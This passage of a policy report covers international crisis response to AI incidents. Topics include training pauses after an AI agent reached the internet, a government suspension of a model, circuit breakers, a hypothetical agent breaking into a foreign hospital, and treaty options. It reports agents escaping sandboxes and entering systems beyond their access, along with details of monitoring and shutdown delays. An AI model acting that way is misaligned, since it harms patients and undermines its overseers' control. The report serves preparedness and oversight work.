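| Some training, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Stricter controls on smaller-scale work |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
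| Training of its most capable models, after an agent reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Tighter isolation, tests of it, and repairs |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training rewards the successful ones, so a model with access to real tools can do real damage while learning. The large run resumed once the new requirements were in place, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI had another reason for caution in August. It could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the critical level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government it would delay the release.

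The September incident gives the best public figures on how fast a company can stop its own system. Monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and there was confusion when it didn't. Because detection accounted for less than a tenth of the delay, a reviewer with permission to stop the run and a switch known to work would have saved far more time than a faster alarm.

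Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It considered the protections sufficient but accepted that future models might find other gaps. It did not need any outsider's agreement to restart. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

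Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both companies continued other development during their pauses. Because these pauses were partial and meant to repair safeguards, they are poor evidence about the binding halt that some campaigners want.

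### Whether one decision can protect everyone

A single company can stop an incident from spreading across borders when everything dangerous runs on its own servers. The June suspension took effect in every country within hours, faster than any negotiated arrangement could have, and needed no foreign government's consent.

The suspension would have achieved much less if the problem had also existed elsewhere. Suspending one company's model does nothing about similar models from its competitors, published weights, or damage an agent has already done to a victim's files. Pausing training has an even narrower effect. When OpenAI stopped its large run, it reduced its own risk but not its competitors', and they gained several weeks on it.

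Another difficulty is that the people who make the decision don't suffer most of the harm. The US government didn't have to consider a clinic abroad that relied on Fable 5, and may not have known such a clinic existed. Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI* reports that after the suspension, the European Commission's spokesman said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and Britain's AI minister called access to AI capabilities essential. The Dong-Ilbo's column *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) urged South Korea to build its own models for defence and government, and to spread other work across several suppliers.

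That is sensible advice for South Korea, and it would reduce the harm from the next suspension. But if many countries follow it, an American order will reach fewer of the systems in use. Washington's power to act for everyone depends partly on other countries trusting it enough to keep using American models, and it lost some of that trust in June by acting on a danger that may not have been real.

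Governments could reduce this problem without sharing the power to suspend a model. A government that suspends one could tell the others immediately, give its reason, exempt a short list of essential users such as hospitals, and set a date to review the decision. Companies would have to identify the essential users beforehand. An exemption would have been hard to arrange in June, because Anthropic couldn't even separate Americans from foreigners.

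Washington does not always need a formal order to limit a release. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it complied with a government request to release the model first to a small group of trusted partners, but warned that this should not become the long-term default. A request is quicker and less disruptive than a recall, but it leaves even less for a court or a foreign government to examine.

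### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges publish their circuit-breaker thresholds in advance, and trading stops without anyone having to decide.

| Market | Fall in the main index | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| United States | 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| United States | 20% | The market closes for the day |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | Trading stopped for 15 minutes |
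| China, January 2016 | 7% | The market closed for the day |

The two shorter US halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The Chinese rules used the CSI 300, an index of large companies, and applied to rises as well as falls.

China's stock market circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 per cent and trading stopped. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening, and the market closed about two minutes after the halt ended. The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening.

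Critics said the circuit breaker had sped up the selling. An investor who sees the index down 5 per cent knows that if it falls 7 per cent he won't be able to sell until the next day, so he sells now, and his sale pushes the index closer to 7 per cent. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, shows that it can occur even when investors are perfectly rational.

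The evidence from China fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. After the breaker was removed, the index closed about 5 per cent down on 11 January and about 6 per cent down on 26 January, short of 7 per cent both times. But four days is a small sample, and there was other bad news. China's currency was weakening, and investors feared that large shareholders would sell when a ban on their sales expired. Shares also kept falling for the rest of January without a breaker. The regulator said that the breaker had not been the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

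American experience suggests that the narrow gap between the thresholds was a large part of the problem. On one day in October 1997, the Dow Jones index hit both US thresholds, which were falls of 350 and 550 points, or about 4.5 and 7.1 per cent. Trading stopped for half an hour at the first, and the index hit the second 24 minutes after trading resumed. Regulators then set the thresholds much further apart. In March 2020 the market hit the 7 per cent threshold on four days but never fell as far as the next one, at 13 per cent. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, though the exchanges and brokers in it were judging their own system, and the US central bank was also intervening heavily.

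For AI, the magnet effect matters most when businesses can see that a government is about to suspend a service. Customers might rush their most urgent jobs through, and a company might be tempted to rate an incident just below the threshold. The effect is a weaker objection to revoking a runaway agent's credentials, because the agent doesn't panic as traders do. A wide gap between a brief pause and a full suspension would still help, because it gives engineers time to find out whether the pause has worked.

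AI also lacks a public, undisputed measure like the S&P 500. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. The current version scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would have scored low on the first. A few agreed levels might have replaced an argument by letter and social media. Companies shouldn't set the scale alone, though, since they would benefit from a high threshold. The US circuit breakers also depend on a shared rule, because if only one exchange halted, trading would move to the others.

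False alarms are more tolerable when a halt is short. The formula for alerts, F / (F + M), applies here too, with F as the cost of a needless halt and M as the harm that a justified one prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending a model costs its users $1 million an hour and a justified halt prevents $100 million of harm. A 15-minute halt costs $250,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance that it is justified is above about 0.25 per cent. A 19-day suspension costs $456 million, so that chance must be above 82 per cent. Officials can therefore halt a service briefly on slight evidence but need much stronger evidence to extend the halt.

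Restarting is harder for AI than for a stock exchange. Traders may calm down in 15 minutes, but an agent that still has a hospital's passwords is just as dangerous after the pause. The agent should stay off until someone has shown that the cause is gone. A government order against a whole commercial service, however, should lapse after a few days unless the government renews it and gives reasons. Under such a rule, Washington would have had to give reasons in the first week of the Fable 5 suspension to keep it in force. Chatham House would also have the courts limit such emergency powers.

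Governments are unlikely to agree soon on an automatic international circuit breaker for AI. Even stock exchanges have not built one, though they measure the same thing in the same units. When New York halts trading, London can carry on.

### Human control of military decisions

In a military operation, the equivalent of a fire-break is a person who must approve an attack before it starts, and who can stop a machine's mistaken recommendation from leading to an exchange of fire. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. His case shows why governments want a person in that position, though one case can't show how often people would judge correctly.

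The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026 has a similar aim, but its scope is unclear. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent spoke of keeping humans involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but said in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A missile battery firing at a single drone would fall under the first wording but probably not the second.

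VOA found that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so a Chinese or American commander can't look up what his leader has promised. The White House did publish a narrower understanding in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has announced a way to check the other's compliance, and it is hard to think of one that either would accept. Inspectors would need access to command software, and a programmer could remove the approval step after they left. An officer could also be present without exercising control, for instance if he has ten seconds to approve a list of targets that takes longer to read. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely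 on the machine's recommendations.

The understanding may still be useful as a political commitment, because officials can now ask each other which operations count as major and how long a person must have to decide. Until they have answers, neither side should relax its precautions because of the understanding. It also doesn't cover the hospital case, since a company's agent can enter a foreign hospital without any military decision.

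### The fire-break for the hospital

At hour 10, the company in State A should revoke the agent's credentials and disconnect its other copies of the agent from outside networks. It doesn't yet know why the agent entered the hospital's systems, so it can't assume the other copies are working as intended. It should leave the rest of its service running.

The table gives the cost to other customers over twelve hours. It assumes the company runs 500 other copies of the agent, each doing work worth $40 an hour, and two million people use the underlying model and each get $1 of value from it an hour. All these numbers are invented. The last column applies the formula for halts, assuming another hospital outage would cost $10 million.

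| Measure | Cost over 12 hours | Worthwhile if the chance of preventing another outage exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the other 500 copies | $240,000 | 2.3% |
| Suspend the whole model | $24 million | 71% |

When one agent has just broken into a hospital, a 2.3 per cent chance that another will do the same is easy to believe, but a 71 per cent chance is hard to believe, at least until a second case appears. Suspending the whole model could also hurt patients, because other hospitals may be using it to write up notes or sort test results.

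Revoking the credentials barely affects other customers, but it could leave the hospital's files half changed. The hospital must also isolate its damaged servers, because it can't yet trust the company's word that the agent has stopped. Doctors then have to send for test results by hand, and ambulances may stay diverted for several more hours. So State B suffers the worst of the harm, even though the agent belonged to a company in State A.

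State A reported in its first message that the company had revoked the passwords at 10:30. If the company had prepared a single command for this, it could have revoked them within minutes of noticing the agent. If State B's technicians then report that files were still changing at 10:50, the company should shut down every copy of the agent, and State A should be ready to order the shutdown if the company hesitates. Meanwhile, State B should disconnect the hospital from all outside networks, since whatever is changing the files may no longer depend on the company's computers.

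The company can restore the other copies one customer at a time, once it has found the cause and an engineer from outside the team that built the agent has approved the repair. If it has not found the cause by hour 22, it should tell those customers why they are still waiting and when it will next decide whether to restore their copies. The agent that entered the hospital should stay off until States B and C have both searched their systems and found no further activity.

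## Preparing and rehearsing a joint response

By the time State C is searching its systems, the hospital incident involves at least five organisations: the company, the hospital and three governments. None of them can give orders to all the others, so each has to know in advance what it will do and what it can expect from the rest.

### What each state needs beforehand

Each government needs a lead authority, an office that takes charge of an AI incident without waiting for ministers to decide whose job it is. In State B, the health ministry, the police, the data protection regulator and the cyber centre could all claim the hospital case, or each could assume that another was handling it. The lead authority must be able to summon the others and settle their disputes, even if they have more expertise. Chatham House suggests emergency powers that take effect automatically when a stated condition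 is met. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict a system temporarily and open the international channels.

A desk open around the clock has to cover 168 hours a week. If each officer works 35 hours, filling one seat takes nearly five people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A small country would probably do better to train the staff of an existing cyber desk than to open a new desk.

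The written procedure should be short enough for a tired duty officer to follow. It should list whom to call, what the officer may share, what she may order on her own authority and when to wake a minister. It should also name a deputy for everyone on the list and set how long to wait before trying the deputy. In the Medicare case, Australian officials took eight days to pass OpenAI's email from the agency to the prime minister's office. A time limit at each step would have exposed the delay on the first day.

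Technicians also need legal permission to share data. EU law can treat network addresses as personal data, and a hospital's logs may contain patients' names. A lawyer who is first asked about this during an emergency will probably advise waiting. Governments can avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand on a few kinds of data that technicians may exchange in an emergency, such as times, network addresses and digital fingerprints of altered files. Companies need similar permission in their contracts with customers.

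### Help for states without experts

State C may have nobody who can tell an AI agent's traces from those of an ordinary hacker. Chatham House proposes cross-border teams of experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes, similar to the medical teams the WHO assembles during outbreaks. The institutes already test models jointly and have agreements with developers, so they can get information that other outsiders can't. Chatham House also suggests regional crisis hubs and shared forensic laboratories for countries with few specialists.

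This plan is weak where countries have the fewest experts, because they are often outside the alliances that would supply the teams. They would need a separate agreement, which could be modelled on the nuclear assistance convention that governments adopted in 1986 along with the one on notification. Under the assistance convention, a state asked for help must promptly say whether it can provide any and on what terms. The state that asked directs the work on its own territory. The convention also covers who pays and the helpers' legal protection.

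An AI agreement would have to settle the same points, and also what the helpers may do with what they learn. A foreign team that repairs State C's hospital networks will discover weaknesses that its government might later use for spying. State C could reduce this risk by having its own technicians run the searches while the foreign experts advise by telephone and see only the results.

### The Scenario Response Registry

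Even if every organisation has a plan, the plans may not fit together. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, to discover this before an incident. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disrupts the safety systems of a biological laboratory.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans in a standard format. Each plan gives the threshold for acting, the action, and the staff or money set aside for it.
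3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. The organisations hold drills, and the panel uses the results, along with any real incidents, to update the scenarios. The organisations then revise their plans.

Mengesha reports no pilot, so the table shows what the third step might find in the hospital case. The plans are invented.

| Filed by | Plan | Hidden assumption |
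|---|---|---|
| Company in State A | If an agent enters an outside network, revoke its credentials and ask the cloud provider to freeze its servers | The cloud provider will act at night |
| Cloud provider | If a customer asks for a freeze, carry it out once the legal team approves | Requests arrive in office hours |
| State A's desk | If a company reports an incident, warn the affected states within 20 minutes | The company knows which states are affected |
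| Hospital in State B | If computers fail, send ambulances to the nearest other hospital | That hospital's computers still work |

Each plan is sensible by itself, but reading the first two together shows that nobody can freeze the servers at two in the morning. The cloud provider could fix that by keeping one lawyer on call.

The need for secrecy limits how widely such a registry can be shared. A detailed plan would show attackers which actions stay below the threshold, and it would show competitors how a company judges its own models. Mengesha would therefore open the scenarios to many readers but restrict the plans to the authority and the organisations concerned. This could work within a country or between close allies. He suggests starting there because he considers global coordination unrealistic for now. The United States and China could still exchange the parts that affect each other,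 such as whom they would call, what they would ask for and how soon they would answer. Each would have to find the gaps in its domestic plans without the other's help.

The registry also needs a way to make organisations keep their promises. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. A company might also post a bond, money that it loses if its own trigger is met and it fails to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model would cost the company $20 million, and that the registry has a 50 per cent chance of finding out if the company ignores its trigger. If the company cares only about money, the bond must exceed $40 million to make it act.

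But a bond also gives the company a reason to choose a trigger that it will hardly ever meet. The panel would have to set a minimum, and companies would lobby it to keep the scenarios narrow. Mengesha acknowledges that risk and the opposite one, that officials will widen the scenarios to gain more power. Rewards for written plans also favour companies that write well. It would be better to base the rewards on how a company performs in an unannounced drill.

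None of these penalties would work on governments. No registry could take a bond from State A for keeping quiet about an incident, although other governments could compare its conduct with its plan. The registry would therefore be most useful for organisations that already want to cooperate but don't know that their plans conflict.

### Who is prepared now

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares the readiness of 24 countries, including the United States, Australia, Brazil and Ethiopia. The Conference is a Chinese-led organisation based in Beijing. One of the project's two leaders works at the University of Cambridge, but most of the writers work at Chinese institutions, and China is among the countries they assessed.

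The researchers used public documents up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an emergency plan that covers AI. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. They describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

To reach either of the top two tiers for emergency response, a country must have a plan that covers AI and have either held an exercise or handled a real incident. It also needs at least one supporting element, such as coordination between agencies or a review after an incident.

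| Arrangement | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI risks | 16 |
| Coordination between agencies, and a regulator | 13 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment, including suspending or restricting systems | 5 |

The second and third figures are calculated from the study's rounded percentages and totals. The table suggests that governments are better at watching for trouble than at handling it or warning their neighbours. High-income countries did better overall, but only three of the 24 countries were in the two lowest income groups, which is too few to say much about poorer countries. The study doesn't rank the countries or give them overall scores.

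These results could understate readiness. The researchers recorded a no when they found no evidence, so a secret plan counts as no plan. They also excluded general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI, although an ordinary cyber team would probably be the first to help the hospital. But the results could also overstate readiness, because yes-or-no questions don't measure how quickly anyone responds, and an inbox that staff check once a day still counts as an official channel.

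Such scores may be informative about countries on average and still be badly wrong about one of them, as happened with pandemic preparedness. In 2019 an index of 195 countries ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had heavy death tolls from COVID-19. Later research that adjusted for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, although the United States remained an exception.

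### China's emergency plan

China's general emergency system covers AI incidents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers that require monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

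In September 2025 the national committee for cybersecurity standards applied the same phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. The committee asks providers to prepare for emergencies, monitor continuously, act quickly and assess their own response afterwards.

An advantage of using an existing system is that local officials already know its phases from floods and epidemics. But Zhang and colleagues find that measures to reduce catastrophic risk while companies are still building models remain underdeveloped. Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. The researchers recommend that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities and make developers commit to safeguards in advance. These proposals would mostly strengthen prevention, and the researchers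 compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

In early 2026, after the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments, regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. This is some evidence of how the authorities act within their own country before a disaster, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they would warn a foreign government during one.

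### What existed before three earlier crises

Chatham House compares three crises to find out what helps governments respond. It chose them for their variety, so they are useful illustrations but can't prove which factor made the difference.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks already had the power to make emergency loans. They used it alongside finance ministries in the United States and Europe as banks failed and more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Having that power in advance very probably limited the damage. But the US bank rescue fund needed a new law, which the House of Representatives voted down on 29 September 2008 before Congress passed a revised version four days later. Even a delay that short would be serious in an incident that spreads in hours.

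The international bodies that took charge afterwards were also developed from older ones. The G20, which had been a forum for finance ministers, became the main venue for economic cooperation between leaders, and the Financial Stability Forum became the stronger Financial Stability Board. Regulators now score the largest banks by their importance to the financial system, and a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

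Britain's National Cyber Security Centre opened in October 2016, seven months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of England's NHS trusts. The centre improved the response, which its technical reputation and informal contacts in private companies helped it to coordinate. But the decisive step came from an independent researcher outside the official arrangements, who stopped the attack spreading on the first evening by buying an internet domain name written into the malicious code.

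The NHS also had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally. Britain's National Audit Office later found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response, because the NHS had not rehearsed for a national attack. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally. Chatham House blames the lack of any institution with the authority or a prepared mechanism to act.

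Before COVID-19, governments had the most elaborate international arrangement of the three, the International Health Regulations. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but it could not make governments act together, and its warning did little to produce a joint response. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, China imposed strict quarantines, and New Zealand at first kept the virus out almost entirely. Official figures put deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

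The cases suggest that an existing institution helps most when it can act on its own authority. An AI desk that could only forward messages would lack that authority, which would make it more like the WHO than a central bank.

Crises also produce bad rules. Poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the reforms, which Chatham House thinks helped entrench inequality. Haste causes problems too. Seventeen days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, without defining terrorism. Some governments then used broad definitions against their political opponents. The order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a smaller example, because the letter to Anthropic didn't specify what to fix.

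Governments can lower this risk by deciding beforehand whom they will consult and when emergency measures expire. They should also invite countries like State C to the exercises, because a country involved only as a victim will have little influence on the rules that follow.

### What an exercise can show

Players in a tabletop exercise talk through what they would do, while those in a live exercise send the messages and operate the switches. The difference matters for AI because a discussion can miss a safeguard that doesn't work. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff expected a training run to stop automatically, but it didn't. In a tabletop exercise of the same incident, staff would probably have assumed that the stop worked.

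A live exercise should also test every step in sequence, because separate tests could make each office look reliable even if the whole response often fails. If a response has five steps and each works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five work only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held a four-hour tabletop exercise on AI incidents in June 2024 with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. After a second exercise that September, it published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and agencies should share information. The playbook can help future participants, but it doesn't show outsiders how quickly people acted in the exercises. At least seven countries have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since the start of 2024, judging by the World Internet Conference's top two tiers for cross-border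 warnings, which admit only countries that have done so.

Disaster responders have gone further. Simon, who studied emergency communication before he turned to AI agents, describes how responders from independent organisations agreed on a standard procedure for using social media in emergencies. Israeli and Jordanian responders practised coordinating across their border in a simulated earthquake. In a cross-border search-and-rescue exercise that Simon ran, the team using social media found 95.45 per cent of the simulated casualties, compared with 86.36 per cent for the team using only conventional methods.

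Those percentages match 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may be two people, which could be chance. The exercise is better evidence that responders from neighbouring countries can follow a common procedure than that a particular tool saves lives.

Simon thinks AI companies, cloud providers and regulators need a procedure agreed in the same way. It would define which incidents to report, preserve the evidence and set the terms on which independent investigators can see it. He also wants a designated authority to coordinate the response. The comparison is helpful but limited. Nobody causes an earthquake, so Israeli and Jordanian responders had no reason to hide where the tremor started, but a company or government may have good reason to hide where an agent came from.

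An exercise is poor evidence of how leaders will behave in a real crisis. An official playing a minister can offer to share secret logs because no voter or rival will hear about it, and the players know that the crisis will end when the exercise does. Organisers can also test only the failures they have thought of, so exercises are much better at exposing faults than at proving there are none.

### How an inspector could tell

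An inspector who wants to know whether an arrangement works should ask for records, not for the plan.

| What to check | Sign that it works | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Someone answered an unannounced call at 3am last month | A list of names that nobody has rung |
| Response time | A log with every test result, including the slowest | A promise to reply "promptly" |
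| Authority | In a drill, the duty officer ordered a stop without calling a minister | The plan says that officials "may consider" measures |
| Data sharing | Technicians in two countries have exchanged a sample log | Lawyers are still reviewing the agreement |
| Corrected faults | A fault from the last drill, the date of the repair and a second test | A report that calls the drill a success |

The last row may be the most revealing, because almost any serious drill exposes a fault, and an arrangement with no recorded faults has probably never had one. The World Internet Conference also looks for records showing that officials checked their repairs after an incident, but a country can reach the conference's second-highest tier for emergency response without such records.

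The number of tests matters as well. If a desk has answered all n test calls on time, and the calls came at random hours, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After five successful calls, that limit is still about 45 per cent, so the desk could be missing nearly half of all calls. The limit falls to about 14 per cent after 20 successful calls and about 6 per cent after a year of successful weekly calls. One successful test is therefore very weak evidence that the desk is reliable.

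### The first 24 hours at the hospital

The table shows how people who have prepared for the hospital case would handle it. In this example, State C has no AI specialists and has arranged for help from a fourth country, State D. All times are counted from the agent's first intrusion. Those after 11:35 are targets, except for the update State A has promised at 13:00.

| Time | Who acts | Task |
|---|---|---|
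| 6:00 | Hospital in State B | Divert ambulances, save the logs and report an unexplained failure to State B's lead authority |
| 7:00 | State B's lead authority | Send technicians and ask other countries' desks whether they are seeing similar failures |
| 7:15 | State A's desk | Acknowledge, and ask AI companies to check whether their agents have contacted the hospital |
| 10:00 to 10:30 | Company in State A | Find the agent, revoke its credentials, disconnect the other copies and preserve the logs |
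| 11:00 | Company | Report to State A |
| 11:20 | State A's desk | Warn States B and C |
| 11:35 | States B and C | Acknowledge the warning; if either doesn't, State A tries its second contact |
| 12:00 | State B's technicians | Report that files were still changing at 10:50, and disconnect the hospital from outside networks |
| 12:15 | Company | Shut down every copy of the agent; if it hesitates, State A orders it to |
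| 12:30 | States C and D | Search State C's systems, with State D's experts advising |
| 13:00 | State A's desk | Send the promised update |
| 14:00 | All the desks | Hand over to a second shift, in writing |
| 16:00 | States A, B and C | Compare logs and agree on which facts to publish |
| 18:00 | State B | Tell the public what has failed, where patients should go and what is still unknown |
| 22:00 | Company | Decide whether any other copies can return, and tell customers |
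| 24:00 | State B's lead authority | Review what is still out of service and name someone to lead the investigation |

The enquiry at 7:00 could save the most time. If the company had searched its logs when State A's desk passed on the question, it might have found the agent more than two hours earlier. The company would need the hospital's network addresses for that search, so State B should include them in the enquiry even though it doesn't yet suspect an AI agent.

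The handover at 14:00 is easy to forget. Anyone who started at hour 6 has worked for eight hours by then, and without a handover would have worked for 18 by the end of the day. A tired official who goes home without writing down that State C is still searching could leave her replacement thinking that the incident is over.

The three governments could rehearse the period from 11:00 to 13:00 in one morning, using a harmless test agent and a spare server. After the company says the agent has stopped, State B's technicians should keep one file changing without telling the company or State A's desk. They should then time how long it takes for someone to shut down the other copies.

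## What a treaty adds, and when one is needed

States A, B and C could hold that rehearsal without a treaty. Their desk officers could arrange it by email, and no parliament would have to vote. But if State A later stopped answering messages, the other two would have no clear legal complaint. A treaty would give them one, though it would usually take longer to agree, and State A could still break it.

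### Six differences

Governments can base a crisis mechanism on a treaty, a political commitment between leaders, or a working arrangement between the officials who will run it.

| | Treaty | Political commitment | Working arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | International law | The leaders' word | Officials' instructions |
| Time to agree | Five months (nuclear accidents, 1986) to more than 13 years (autonomous weapons, unfinished) | One meeting (Trump and Xi, 2026) to 11 years (cyber norms) | Often weeks or months |
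| Membership | States that formally consent | States that endorse it | Offices that take part |
| Verification | Inspections, if the text provides for them | Usually voluntary reports | Whatever each desk can check in its own records |
| Consequences of breach | A legal claim, and sometimes a court or sanctions | Embarrassment or retaliation | The other desk shares less |
| Change of government | Stays in force until a state withdraws, often after a notice period | A new leader can drop it in a speech | Lasts until someone cuts the staff or forbids contact |

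The ranges in the second row overlap, so non-binding agreements are not always faster than binding ones. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that the UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 and that efforts to negotiate a binding treaty recently suffered a setback. But voluntary rules for cyberspace were also slow. A UN expert group first met in 2004 and produced its 11 norms of state behaviour only in 2015, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Some binding agreements are much faster. The US-Soviet accidents agreement took effect the day the two governments signed it in 1971, because an American president can conclude some binding agreements without a Senate vote.

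Voluntary texts don't always attract more countries than treaties do. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of more than 80 countries endorsed a set of non-binding principles on military AI, and the United States and China both declined, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which cites Reuters.

A treaty slows a country's exit but rarely prevents it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the American order on reporting training runs, with immediate effect. He also ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization that day, but he had to give a year's notice, so the country left only in January 2026. A year's notice gives other governments enough time to replace a departing partner.

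### The two nuclear conventions of 1986

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded, governments put two crisis mechanisms into treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | The reactor explodes |
| 21 May 1986 | The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides to have two agreements drafted |
| Mid-August 1986 | Experts from 62 countries finish both drafts, within five weeks |
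| 26 September 1986 | The IAEA's member states adopt both |
| 27 October 1986 | The notification convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | The assistance convention enters into force |

The experts worked from existing texts. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, describes a Nordic assistance agreement from 1963, model agreements that the IAEA circulated in 1967, and guidelines on assistance and on reporting accidents from 1984 and 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had helped to draft the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the notification convention. The guidelines were voluntary, and the Soviet Union still failed to report the Chernobyl accident promptly. The accident gave governments a reason to turn the guidelines into law, and most of the drafting was already done. The conventions also needed the consent of only three states to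 take effect.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify affected countries "forthwith" of an accident's nature, time and location, and to promptly send them any information that would help limit the harm. The state must also keep a contact point available at all times.

But the convention sets no deadline in hours and provides for no inspections. The state that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release could matter abroad. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in reporting Chernobyl on officials who had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross the border. Officials who made the same mistake under the convention could honestly believe they had nothing to report. If another state complained, the two would have to negotiate for up to a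 year before either could go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and a state can opt out of both when it joins.

Accidents with nuclear weapons are not on the list of events that states must report. Article 3 allows states to report other accidents voluntarily, and the five main nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would.

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) does not require any state to send help, but it removes some reasons for refusing. The state that asks for help must protect foreign helpers from arrest and from lawsuits over their work, although it can opt out of these duties when it joins. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the assistance. A similar confidentiality clause in an AI agreement would give State C some protection against spying by foreign experts, but State C would have no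 good way to check that the experts obeyed it.

### The record at Fukushima

The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident struck at 05:46 universal time on 11 March 2011. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2011) gives times for its own response. The table converts these times into time since the earthquake.

| Time since the earthquake | What happened |
|---|---|
| 56 minutes | The IAEA's seismic centre alerts its emergency system |
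| 1 hour 35 minutes | The IAEA reaches Japan's official contact point |
| 2 hours 2 minutes | The IAEA offers Japan help |
| 2 hours 20 minutes | The IAEA posts Japan's first message for other governments |
| 3 hours 10 minutes | Another government asks about the safety of Japan's reactors |

This was fast, partly because of the contact points that the conventions require. The binding duties mattered much less. Japan never invoked the assistance convention, although 22 countries offered help. It gave information under Article 3, the voluntary part of the notification convention, even though the accident later received the highest severity rating. The IAEA also had to send liaison officers to Tokyo to improve communication with the Japanese regulator.

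The IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not anyone invokes the conventions, so the system might have worked as well under a political commitment. But governments might never have paid for a desk staffed around the clock if the conventions had not required one. The account of how well the system worked is also the IAEA's own. The comparison with AI is limited too, because seismometers around the world picked up the earthquake within minutes, whereas no instrument outside the company would have shown that State A's agent had entered a hospital.

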